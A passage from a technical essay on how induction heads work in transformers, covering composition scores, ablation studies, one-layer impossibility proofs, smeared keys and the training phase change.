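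They considered whether this was circular, since they had picked the heads for their high key composition. They answered that high composition gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues. The later correction weakens this defence somewhat. In the single-direction case, the numerator of the accidental score equals the absolute value of the product's one non-zero eigenvalue, so the diagram favoured heads with large eigenvalues from the start. However, it didn't favour positive eigenvalues over negative ones, and it didn't involve the induction heads' OV circuits at all, so most of the evidence still holds.

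Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee copying. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

where each column lists the effects of attending to one token. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to the first token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 3. Because the eigenvalues always add up to the same total as the diagonal, positive ones show that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues regard the test as strong evidence but not proof.

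An alternative is to inspect the diagonal directly or count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. *Induction in Both Directions* takes this approach with a random sample of 26 vocabulary tokens and finds that attending to a token tends to raise that token's logit at the gap. Every such test depends on what counts as copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. A test for copying individual tokens could miss this kind of copying.

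### The size of the search

In a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the number of pairs with one head in an earlier layer and one in a later layer is

$$H^2 \cdot \frac{L(L-1)}{2}$$

Each pair has three scores, for query, key and value composition.

| Layers × heads per layer | Head pairs | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 12 | 144 | 432 |
| 12 × 12 (GPT-2 Small) | 9,504 | 28,512 |
| 40 × 40 | 1,248,000 | 3,744,000 |

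A person can look through 432 scores in an afternoon but not 3.7 million, although a computer can calculate that many easily if it keeps the matrices in factored form. Even with a threshold that only one random score in a thousand exceeds, about 3,700 would pass by chance. Besides these pairs, the 40-layer model has about 632 million possible chains of three heads in different layers, and a pairwise score can't establish that a chain works as a unit.

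Any search therefore has to rank the pairs and examine only the top ones, so the choice of measure matters. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the composition score with their own alternative on all 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 Small. Overall, the two rankings agreed well, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this drop is a selection effect, because a pair needs only one high score to be included. Even so, two researchers using equally defensible measures would have examined largely different pairs.

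### What lies between the heads

The score treats the later head as if it read the earlier head's output directly. Most models have other operations in between, including layer normalisation, which affects every head. Before a layer reads the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned weight and bias to each dimension. Elhage and colleagues show how to fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weight matrices.

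The division depends on the text. If other components have made the stream ten times larger by the time the later head reads it, the earlier head's contribution shrinks to about a tenth, and the two heads' weights don't show this. Folding in the rest also causes a problem, because two equivalent descriptions of the same model can give different composition scores. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that preprocessing of this kind substantially changed the scores in GPT-2 Small, although it leaves the model's outputs the same.

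MLP layers are a bigger problem. An MLP between two heads can read what the earlier head wrote, transform it and write the result somewhere else for the later head to use. The composition score misses this route because the transformation is non-linear and no single matrix product describes it. The score can also overstate the direct connection. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads clear information from the residual stream by writing its negative, so a later head's weights might match a signal that has already been removed. Their two-layer model had no MLPs and no layers between the two heads, which made it about the most favourable case for the score.

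Newer architectures raise further difficulties. With rotary position encoding, the model rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on position before comparing them, so there is no single matrix $W_{QK}$ to put into the formula. For this reason, *Talking Heads* does not calculate query and key scores for such models. We can still examine which part of the stream the keys read, because the rotation comes afterwards. But in many recent models, several heads share one set of key and value weights. These heads all have the same keys, so the key weights alone can't distinguish between them, even if their queries differ.

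### Searching larger models

The composition score works much less well in GPT-2 Small than in the two-layer model. *Talking Heads* tested it on pairs of heads already known to interact in indirect object identification, a task in which the model should continue "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Inhibition heads help by turning a later head's attention away from the repeated name, "John". The known pairs did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

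Splitting each head into its 64 single-direction components gave much clearer results. For example, one component of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above that head's average component in its connection to the later head. Removing an inhibition head's top-scoring component generally weakened the inhibition by 7–14%, so these connections affect what the model does. Starting from one such component, the researchers could find much of the known circuit from the weights alone.

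The same method failed on induction. When previous-token head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11) was split into components and each was scored against an induction head in the next layer, none stood out. A likely reason is that a previous-token head has to pass on more information than an inhibition head. An inhibition head only has to indicate whether to avoid the first name or the second, which takes one direction. A previous-token head has to indicate which of some 50,000 tokens came before, which probably takes many directions.

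Yamagiwa and colleagues propose an alternative that suits this case better. Their Projection Kernel ignores strengths and measures how much the 64-dimensional subspace that one head writes to overlaps with the subspace that another head reads from. If the two subspaces share some directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the score is the number of shared dimensions. Random subspaces in GPT-2 Small would score about 5.3 out of 64.

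In a two-layer attention-only model, the Projection Kernel was high between the strongest induction head and each of two previous-token heads. The composition score was high for only one of those pairs and was noisier elsewhere. But neither previous-token head had a high value with the second-strongest induction head. In GPT-2 Small, the Projection Kernel linked previous-token heads, including 4.11, to induction heads. It also gave high values for key composition between head 4.7 and many later heads. Head 4.7 mostly attends to its own position, and it is unclear whether it adds anything to what the residual stream already carries.

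Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the measures by scoring how well each ranked heads with known roles near the top, with 1 as a perfect score. For key composition in GPT-2 Small, the Projection Kernel scored 0.451 and the composition score 0.352. In the small Qwen2 model they tested, a simplified composition score did slightly better than the Projection Kernel, 0.379 to 0.369. All of these models have fewer than a billion parameters. The comparison also favours measures that find what researchers already knew, and as Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge, the other measures might be detecting real connections that nobody has labelled.

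In the Pythia family, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that heads with the induction attention pattern have stronger key composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers do (p ≤ 0.0083 throughout). But the researchers had already sorted the heads into groups by running the models, and comparing known groups is much easier than finding one unknown pair among thousands.

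Much recent work combines weights with activations. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) traced signals between GPT-2 Small's heads on the indirect object task and found that a head's singular vectors separate the signal well from everything else in the residual stream. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats each head as a set of channels that open only when the tokens at both ends activate the right singular vectors. On this view, the weights determine which channels exist, but finding out which ones the model uses requires running it. A method from the Transformer Circuits Thread also requires running the model on a text, because it breaks an attention score down into pairs of features, one active at each position.

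Weights can also show that a head's label is too simple. *Weights Read and Write Features* splits head 4.11 into components and examines its attention from "went" back to "John". Some of the main contributions came from components that respond to names, and removing them suppressed the previous-token pattern. A score for the whole head would combine these components with the rest.

Another option is to search a smaller space. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses theory to identify a low-dimensional set of weight structures that matter for induction-like tasks, and searches for circuits only there. In deep attention-only models with one head per layer, trained on a two-step version of induction, the search recovered two circuits. It also found extra directions that slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens, which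 methods that work with whole heads would miss. The method relies on knowing the type of task beforehand, so it is better suited to working out how a model performs induction than to discovering that it does.

*Talking Heads* comes closest to a discovery from weights alone. The researchers searched for components that connect strongly to the QK circuit of head 9.9, which copies names in the indirect object task, and found four heads that earlier work had not linked to copying. Head 8.3 had the strongest connection. The weights did not show what it was for, so the researchers ran the model on ordinary text and saw that 8.3 often attends to words that could plausibly come next. In another test, it attended to "pork" much more strongly from "eating" than from "drinking". But when they added the component's direction to the residual stream, 9.9's attention to those words rose only slightly on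 average, and the results varied between examples.

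## What it means that neither head has the ability

The statement that neither head can continue a repeated pattern by itself combines four different claims:

- *Removal*: removing either head from a trained model removes the ability.
- *Impossibility*: no model of reasonable size with a single ordinary attention layer can do the task.
- *Description*: a correct description of each head by itself does not mention the ability.
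- *Interaction*: the effect of the two heads together is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. If a model has a spare for every head, removing any one head does little, even if a single layer could never do the task. Even when removing a part does stop the model from continuing patterns, that is weak evidence of where the ability comes from, because deleting the embedding matrix would stop it too.

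### Removing heads from a trained model

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested the effect of removing heads from a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads in each layer. Each input showed two images of written characters, each followed by its label, and then one of the two characters again. The model had to give that character's label. The labels were assigned at random for every sequence, so the model could only find the answer in the context. Guessing between the two labels would give 50% accuracy, and the trained model reached 99.99%.

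All eight second-layer heads behaved like induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other barely changed it. But when the researchers removed every second-layer head except the strongest, accuracy was still 98%, and the other seven together did about as well without it. Singh and colleagues therefore warn against relying only on removing components one at a time, because a working component looks irrelevant if others can do the same job.

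The model could learn the task without these spare heads. When the researchers trained it with only one active head in the second layer, it learned somewhat later, whichever head they chose.

The first layer also had spares, since three of its heads were previous-token heads. To see what they contributed, the researchers ran the intact model and recorded its second-layer values. They then removed some first-layer heads and ran the model again with the recorded values in place, so that the removal could only change where the second layer attended. In a second test, they held the attention fixed and let the values change.

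| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with values fixed | Accuracy with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|
| the three previous-token heads | 69.87% | 99.85% |
| the other five | 99.32% | 34.27% |
| all eight | 11% | 55% |

The previous-token heads help the second layer find the right label, since accuracy falls to about 70% without them, though that is still well above guessing. Accuracy collapses only when the other five heads are removed too, so those five must also carry some of the information needed for matching.

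The results with fixed attention show value composition, which the idealised circuit does not use. The other five first-layer heads mainly affected what the second layer copied. Oddly, accuracy was lower with only these five removed than with all the first-layer heads removed. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because the previous-token heads sometimes interfere with copying.

The researchers also left just one head active in each layer, again with the values fixed. The best pair reached 90%. That pair's previous-token head could also support two other induction heads, and its induction head could work with any of the three previous-token heads. The wiring was many-to-many, so no single pair was the induction circuit.

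In this model, then, removing a single head does not remove the ability. Removing all the heads in one role comes closer to doing so, since accuracy then falls a long way. The experiments on larger models described earlier also fit this reading, because they removed heads in groups of eight or removed every induction head at once. Even for roles, the claim that removing the heads removes the ability is only approximate. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

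### What a single attention layer cannot do

The impossibility claim covers every one-layer model, whatever its weights. The key at B cannot depend on the token before B, but this does not fully prove the claim. A layer has many heads, and the softmax makes the attention on each position depend on the scores of all the others, so a one-layer model might still get the right answer indirectly. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that any such method requires a large model.

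In their version of the task, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose that a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision does this correctly for every sequence of length $n$. Then, even if there are only three different tokens,

$$hmp \;\geq\; \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

for some constant $C$. The size of the model has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the context.

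The proof uses a communication game. Alice has a list of $k$ secret bits, and Bob has a number between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and he must then name the bit at his position in her list. Since Alice doesn't know which bit he needs, she has to send at least $k$ bits.

Sanford and colleagues turn this game into an induction task. They place a marker from Bob before each of Alice's bits: "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others. The sequence ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence (with Alice's bits in bold) is

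0 **1** ? **0** 0 **1** ?

The earlier "?" comes just before Alice's second bit, so a model that solves the induction task gives Bob his answer.

A head's output at the last position is a weighted average, so it splits into Alice's part and Bob's part:

$$\text{output} = \frac{N_{\text{Alice}} + N_{\text{Bob}}}{D_{\text{Alice}} + D_{\text{Bob}}}$$

Each $D$ is a sum of exponentiated attention scores over one person's tokens, and each $N$ is the same sum with every term multiplied by that token's value. In an ordinary first layer, the key and value at a position depend only on the token there and its place in the sequence. Alice knows her own tokens and their places, and she knows that the last token is "?", so she can calculate her part without knowing which bit Bob wants. She sends him $m + 1$ numbers for each head, with a precision proportional to $p$ bits, and he works out the rest. Her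 message is therefore about $Chmp$ bits long. The game cannot be won with a message shorter than $k$ bits, so a model small enough to make the message shorter than that cannot do the task.

The argument fails when there is a second layer. After a previous-token head has acted, the key at each of Alice's bits contains Bob's marker from the position before, so Alice can't calculate her part without knowing which bit Bob wants. The 2024 paper *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* gives evidence that proving limits on two-layer transformers would take a different kind of argument. Small two-layer transformers can check whether two halves of a sequence are identical, even though two people holding one half each would have to exchange almost all of one half to find out.

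The theorem allows queries, keys and values to be any functions of a token and its position, and it doesn't restrict what happens after the attention layer, so adding an MLP there would not help. But it requires a correct answer for every possible sequence, so a smaller one-layer model might still be right most of the time. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) makes a related argument about function composition, where the model has to find $f(g(x))$ from lists of the values of $f$ and $g$. Sanford and colleagues describe that result as a limit on average performance.

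The theorem doesn't rule out an ordinary one-layer model at a context length of 512 tokens, so the word "reasonable" in the claim also needs care. At that length, Alice has 255 tokens to communicate, which would contain only about 4,000 bits even if she could choose each from a vocabulary of 50,000. For a layer with 12 heads, 64 dimensions per head and 16-bit numbers, the product of the three is about 12,000.

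A large enough one-layer model can do the task by brute force. If the embedding has as many dimensions as the context has tokens, a single head can use a separate dimension for each position, attend equally to every position and copy the entire context to the last one. Whatever follows the attention layer can then look up the answer. Such a model would have the ability without an induction head, since its attention would be uniform.

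The theorem matters most in comparison with two-layer models, which need only a fixed number of heads and dimensions and a precision that grows with the logarithm of $n$. When the context grows from 1,000 tokens to a million, the lower bound for one layer increases a thousandfold, while the logarithm only doubles. For small models and short contexts, the evidence comes from training experiments. Elhage and colleagues and Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in their standard one-layer models. Sanford and colleagues cite Bietti and colleagues, who had difficulty training one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers.

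### What two layers can do

Later studies tested whether two layers are still enough when the model has to match several tokens instead of one. In these studies, each sequence comes from a Markov chain of order $k$, so the probabilities for the next token depend on the last $k$ tokens. The model isn't given these probabilities, so it has to find every earlier occurrence of the last $k$ tokens and predict each token in proportion to how often it followed them.

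An obvious solution is to use $k$ heads in the first layer, with one attending one token back, another two tokens back, and so on. *Transformers on Markov data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) shows that depth can replace most of these heads, especially if the model also has MLPs and layer normalisation. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) then shows that two layers with one head each are enough.

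| Type of model | Tokens matched | Attention layers | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention-only | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| attention-only | $k$ | 2 | $k$ in the first |
| attention-only | $k$ | grows with $\log k$ | 1 |
| with MLPs and normalisation | $k$ | 3 | 1 |
| with MLPs and normalisation | $k$ | 2 | 1 |

In the smallest construction, the first-layer head attends to the last $k$ tokens before each position, with three times as much weight on each token as on the next nearer one. For $k = 2$, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Take the sequence from the earlier discussion of longer matches:

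X A B Y A C X A

The position of B stores the mixture 0.25 A + 0.75 X, and the position of C stores 0.25 A + 0.75 Y. The query at the end should combine the last two tokens in the same way, as 0.25 A + 0.75 X. Its cosine similarity with the stored mixture is then 1 at B and 0.1 at C, so the second-layer head attends to B.

But the first-layer head doesn't produce this query, because its mixtures leave out the current token. An MLP between the two layers has to make the query by removing the oldest token from the stored mixture and adding the current one. The MLP can identify the oldest token because that token always has at least two thirds of the weight. Layer normalisation then puts the query and the stored mixtures on the same scale, so only an exact match gets the highest score.

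Two attention heads are enough to match one token, but this construction also needs the MLP for longer matches. A search restricted to pairs of heads would miss the MLP.

These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that training finds them for $k = 1$, but in a simplified model where the MLP already works and training has two separate stages. For longer matches, the evidence is experimental. Rajaraman and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer that came close to the best possible loss for chains of order 4, and three-layer models that did so for order 8. *What One Cannot, Two Can* reports that a two-layer model trained on chains of order 3 put increasing weight on the last three tokens, as its construction predicts.

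### Shifted keys without a second head

The smeared-key experiment by Olsson and colleagues is the strongest challenge to the idea that induction requires two heads. Once each head could blend its keys with those one position back, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier in training than usual.

The sequence A B C A shows what the blend does. Let $s$ be the share of each position's own key in the blend, and suppose that a full match between the current token and a key adds 5 to the attention score:

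| $s$ | Scores at A, B, C, A | Attention on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary keys) | 5, 0, 0, 5 | below 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 0, 2.5 | 0.32 |
| 0 (fully shifted keys) | 0, 5, 0, 0 | 0.98 |

When the keys are fully shifted, a single head attends to B exactly as strongly as the two-head circuit did in the earlier example. If it also copies the token it attends to, it does the whole task. One learned number replaces the previous-token head, which has nearly 200,000 weights in a model with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small.

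This doesn't contradict the theorem of Sanford and colleagues, which assumes that each key depends on only one token. A smeared key depends on two, so Alice's part of the sum would depend on Bob's markers, as it does with a second layer.

The experiment's main result concerns in-context learning in general, so it is indirect evidence of induction. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) gives a direct theoretical result for a similar architecture, in which each head can shift its values as well as its keys. It proves that one layer with a single head can represent induction. The keys and values must be offset from each other, because a head that took both entirely from one position back would find the position of B and copy A instead of B.

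Induction needs shifted keys, or another source of the same information, but not necessarily a second head. With or without a second head, the ability requires both shifting and matching. Whether a single head can have the ability depends on the architecture.

Olsson and colleagues take the experiment to suggest that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement in in-context learning in large models. They note that other mechanisms may also contribute.

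### Whether the induction head already contains induction

The description claim is easiest to assess for the previous-token head. The description given earlier is complete without mentioning repeated patterns, and it would be the same if no later head used this head's output.

Whether the induction head has the ability depends on how it is described. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour, so it has the ability by definition, although two heads together produce that behaviour. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) uses "induction head" more broadly, for a whole transformer that performs the task.

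Described only by its own weights, the induction head compares the current token with whatever certain directions of the residual stream contain at each earlier position, attends to a position where the two match, and raises the probability of the token at that position. This description doesn't mention order or repetition, because another component's weights determine what those directions contain.

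One could reasonably object that the second head already contains induction and merely lacks its input. It does both the matching and the copying, which are the parts most specific to the task, while the previous-token head supplies general-purpose information. The smeared-key experiment also suggests that a head can do everything else once it gets shifted keys from somewhere.

But the input determines *which* task the head performs. Suppose that we leave the second-layer head exactly as it is and change what an earlier head writes in the directions it reads. On the sequence A B C A, the results would be:

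| Stored at each position | Second-layer head attends to | Token it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| the token one back | B | B |
| the position's own token | both copies of A | A |
| the token two back | C | C |

The same weights in the second head could continue a pattern, repeat the current token or skip one ahead, depending on the earlier head it is paired with. "Match and copy" describes all three behaviors, but only the first is induction. To call the second head's ability induction, we have to assume a particular earlier head.

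The previous-token head also has to write its output in directions that the induction head reads. Singh and colleagues took first layers with working previous-token heads from fully trained networks and froze them while a new second layer learned to use them. Learning was fast when the first layer came from a network with the same random starting weights as the new one, and much slower when the starting weights were different, even though the information was just as good. The researchers attribute this to the directions in which the first layer writes, which depend on the starting weights. A trained induction head moved into another model would probably have the same problem, since that model's previous-token head might work well but write in directions the induction head doesn't read.

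The objection is right that the two heads contribute unequally. Someone who had only the second head's weights could conclude that if an earlier component writes the previous token's identity in these directions, the two together will continue repeated patterns. That is close to predicting the ability, but they would need the first head's weights to know whether the condition holds.

### More than the sum of two effects

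The interaction claim can be stated as a number. Let $P$ be the model's performance with both heads, with only one of them, or with neither. The interaction is

$$I = P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{previous-token only}} - P_{\text{induction only}} + P_{\text{neither}}$$

$I$ is zero if the two heads' joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects, and positive if the joint effect is larger.

In the earlier example with a vocabulary of A, B and C, the model gives B a probability of 0.98 when both heads work and 0.18 when only the induction head does. With neither head, it has no basis for a preference and gives each token 0.33. The previous-token head alone leaves this unchanged if its output doesn't affect the logits directly. The interaction is therefore

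$$0.98 - 0.33 - 0.18 + 0.33 = 0.80$$

This is more than the pair's entire gain of 0.65 over having neither head, because the induction head alone makes the prediction worse.

The model that Singh and colleagues trained is consistent with this. With the second-layer values fixed, accuracy was 11% when no first-layer heads were working, so the second layer alone did worse than guessing. The first layer contributed almost nothing directly, since cutting its connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01%.

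The interaction is strongly positive between the circuit's layers but strongly negative within its second layer. The strongest induction head alone and the other seven together each reached about 98%, and all eight together came close to 100%. With guessing at 50% as the baseline, the interaction within the second layer is about −46 percentage points, because each group does almost as well without the other as with it.

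A positive interaction doesn't prove that two heads are connected, because it can also arise from the choice of measurement scale. Suppose two unrelated heads each add 5 to the logit of the correct token, in a vocabulary of 50,000 where every logit starts at zero. One head alone raises the token's probability from 0.00002 to 0.003, but the two together raise it to 0.31. The pair's effect on the probability is about fifty times the sum of the separate effects, even though their effects on the logit add exactly.

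The induction circuit passes the stricter test. In the three-token example, B's logit is 4.83 above the next highest with both heads and 1.25 below the highest with only the induction head. It is level with the others with only the previous-token head and with neither head. The interaction in logits is therefore 4.83 + 1.25 = 6.08.

Even when computed in logits, the measure is symmetric, so it can't show which head supplies input to the other. It also requires a score for performance on the task, so a researcher needs some idea of the ability before measuring it.

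## The phase change in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Three other measurements changed during the same short period in which the induction heads formed. The researchers called this a phase change and compared it to ice melting.

### Four signs in the same window

The phase change has four signs:

- The in-context learning score jumps, which means that the model begins to benefit much more from a long context.
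- Induction heads form, as the prefix-matching scores of some heads rise steeply.
- The loss curve has a bump, a stretch where the loss falls faster than it does just before or just after.
- The trajectory of per-token losses turns, because the model's predictions begin to change in a different way.

The in-context learning score is the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, averaged over many texts. Olsson and colleagues also write it with the sign reversed, so that an improvement lowers the score. Before the phase change, the score is below 0.15 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. Afterwards, it stays at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training. A score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the true token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

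The researchers chose 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and recorded the loss on each token at every checkpoint. Each checkpoint corresponds to a point in a 10,000-dimensional space. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these points vary most. Plotted along those directions, the path of training turns sharply during the phase change.

The small bump in the loss curve is the only place where the curve isn't convex. The curve averages over so many tokens that most new abilities, such as arithmetic, wouldn't visibly change it, so whatever happens at the bump must affect a large share of the model's predictions.

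Olsson and colleagues place the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for the large models is perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. In the small models, with one to six layers, it comes at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. Those models trained on about 10 billion tokens, so the window takes up about a fifth of the run.

The one-layer models show none of the four signs. At least among the small models, the loss curves of deeper models also seem to start separating from the one-layer curve at the bump. A second set of small models, trained only on books, went through the phase change in the same way.

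### Which predictions change

Olsson and colleagues compared the model's loss on each token of the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* before and after the phase change. Most of the differences were in repeated text. For example, the model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", because the name had already appeared several times.

Some predictions got worse after the phase change. When "Mrs Potter" first appears, both earlier instances of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley", so the model predicts "Dursley" again and its loss on "Potter" goes up. This error is stronger evidence of induction than the improvement on "Dursleys", because many kinds of progress would help a model predict a familiar name, but few would make it worse at predicting a new one.

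The researchers offer this passage only as an illustration, and it doesn't show which heads are responsible.

### Removing heads at every checkpoint

In their small models, Olsson and colleagues removed each head in turn at each of 200 checkpoints and measured the losses again, for a total of more than 50,000 ablations. They froze the attention patterns of the intact model so removing a head couldn't change where any other head attended.

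In the small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score. This happens because some tokens can be predicted both from general knowledge of the language and from the context, so when the model loses some of its general knowledge, the context can improve its predictions more.

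Because the attention patterns are frozen in this test, removing a previous-token head doesn't disturb the induction heads, which still attend to the positions it helped them find. The effect attributed to the induction heads therefore comes from the whole circuit. The ablations are good evidence that in-context learning passes through the induction heads, but they can't show how much of it depends on the heads in earlier layers.

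Ablation with frozen attention patterns suits attention-only models because their logits are then close to a sum of separate contributions, and any benefit from context has to come from the heads. In a model with MLPs, a head's effect can depend on what other heads send to the same MLP, and Olsson and colleagues consider the ablations of these models only suggestive.

Two results don't fit the simple account, and the researchers could not explain either. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that is not an induction head developed in the second half of training, and removing it had much the same effect as reversing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others.

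The researchers did no ablations on the full-scale models because ablating them would have taken too much compute. Larger models have more heads, and each run takes more compute, so the total compute grows roughly with the number of parameters to the power 1.33. By that rule, testing the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 10,000 times as much compute as testing the smallest full-scale model, which has 13 million parameters.

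### Other explanations for the coincidence

For the full-scale models, the case rests largely on changes happening at the same time, but their timing is known only coarsely. Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model, with the number of training steps roughly doubling from one to the next. In most of these models, the relevant checkpoints fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside the phase-change window. Two changes a billion tokens apart could easily look simultaneous. The small models have about 40 checkpoints in their window, which makes the coincidence much more convincing.

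The learning rate is a possible confound in the small models because it increased over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the phase change. The one-layer models had the same schedule but no phase change, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation, though it may affect the timing.

A more serious possibility is that the model is learning something broader. This may be when it first learns to compose layers through the residual stream, with induction as only one result. Other pairs of heads might start working together at the same time and account for part of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative for large models, which have more heads available for other kinds of composition.

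One-layer models can't settle this question because they can't compose attention heads at all. The smeared-key experiment is more informative, because it showed that shifted keys are enough for a large improvement in a small model, but it doesn't rule out further compositions in a large one. If those exist, many pairs of heads acquire joint abilities during the phase change, and researchers have identified only the most conspicuous.

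### How much in-context learning depends on induction heads

More than 75% of a model's final in-context learning appears during the phase change, but Olsson and colleagues warn that it would be naive to credit induction heads with the same share. Their case for induction heads is also stronger for the phase change than for the end of training, because the mechanism behind in-context learning can change while the score stays steady. The model keeps getting better at predicting the 50th token, so maintaining the same gap between the 50th and the 500th probably becomes harder, and other mechanisms may contribute more and more.

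The same puzzle appears across model sizes. After the phase change, a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters have about the same score. The large model predicts better at every position in the text, but it gains most of its advantage in the first ten tokens. From then on, both improve by about the same amount.

Olsson and colleagues also searched their largest model for induction heads that do more than literal copying. One helps with translation between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next. Another works on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also pass the test on repeated random tokens. These examples show that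 induction heads can take part in more abstract tasks, but a few chosen examples can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from induction heads.

How to interpret more recent evidence depends on what "in-context learning" means. Olsson and colleagues mean the fall in loss as the context grows, but many other researchers mean few-shot learning, in which a model sees a few worked examples of a task and then does the next one. Few-shot learning seems to depend less on induction heads than on "function vector heads", whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. Barez and colleagues report Yin and Steinhardt's (2025) finding that function vector heads come to dominate few-shot learning. Some of these heads start out as induction heads and change their role during training.

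This counts against the idea that induction heads account for most in-context learning in every sense of the term, but it doesn't contradict the original ablations, which measured something else in much smaller models. The experiments on hierarchical structure described earlier, however, found a heavy dependence on induction heads in models with up to 3 billion parameters, though on a task that favours induction.

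The evidence supports a large role for induction heads wherever the context contains patterns to continue. It is still unknown whether they account for most of the fall in loss in large models trained on ordinary text.

### Whether the sharpness comes from the measure

An ability can look sudden because of how researchers score it. Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, and the model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9. The model passes 0.1% of the time at 0.5, less than 3% at 0.7, and 35% at 0.9.

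Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023 about "emergent abilities", which seem to appear abruptly as models get larger. According to Barez and colleagues, the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases. It doesn't explain all of them, because later studies found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in losses on individual examples and in internal representations. The question matters for forecasting because, if the abruptness comes only from the metric, a better metric would give earlier warning.

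The evidence for the phase change holds up fairly well against this objection. The in-context learning score is the difference between two average losses and has no pass/fail threshold. It shows no jump in one-layer models, so the score alone doesn't produce one. The result also doesn't depend entirely on the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens. Before the phase change, the loss largely stops improving around the 50th token of a text, but afterwards it keeps improving well beyond that.

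*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) compared four measures: the highest prefix-matching score of any head, how much a head's output raises the right token's logit, how often the model ranks the right token first, and that token's average rank. In a model with 125 million parameters, all four changed abruptly at around the same time.

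Accuracy changed slightly later than the other measures because it improves only when the correct token reaches first place. A rise from last place to second has no effect on it. In a model trained with a batch size of 512, this discontinuous measure hid a sharp change rather than creating the appearance of one. The correct token's average rank improved abruptly, but accuracy suggested that the model had failed to learn the task.

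Continuous measures can exaggerate too. The prefix-matching score is a share of attention, so it depends on the softmax. In a context of 512 tokens, suppose that a match adds more and more to the attention score while everything else adds nothing:

| Added by a match | Attention on the right position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 |
| 2.5 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 7.5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.98 |

The left column rises in equal steps, but most of the change in attention comes between 2.5 and 7.5. A head could therefore improve steadily for some time before its prefix-matching score rose much. The time axis also affects how sudden the change looks. A window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a small part of a long training run on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis it is as wide as any other doubling.

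The model's use of context improves quickly on several reasonable measures, but the heads involved may not all change as quickly. Barez and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and colleagues that many heads can gradually become induction-like and together produce a sharp change in the whole model.

### Predicting when the heads form

Aoyama and colleagues looked for a rule that predicts when the phase change happens, which would tell researchers when to expect it. They trained language models with different batch sizes (the number of sequences the model processes before each weight update) and context sizes (the number of tokens in each sequence). Most of these models had only two layers and 50 million parameters, while others had 125 or 350 million. The researchers also included checkpoints from six existing Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

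To date the formation of induction heads, they fitted three straight lines to each model's prefix-matching curve: a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. The formation point is where the first line meets the second. Across 35 models, the number of updates before this point was approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ the context size. Each update uses $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens before the heads form is

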